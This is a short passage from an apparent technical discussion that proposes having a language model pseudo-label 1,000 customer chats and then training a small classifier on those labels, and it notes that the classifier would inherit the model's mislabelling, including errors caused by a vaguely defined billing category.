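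As a compromise, a language model could label the 1,000 unlabelled chats once, with "none of these" as an option, and a small classifier could train on those labels. TLSA does something similar for images by training further on its own predictions. This would avoid most of the delay and keep new chats inside the company. The small classifier would see real chat slang and real loyalty messages during training, but it would also learn the language model's mistakes, including any messages mislabelled because billing was vaguely defined.
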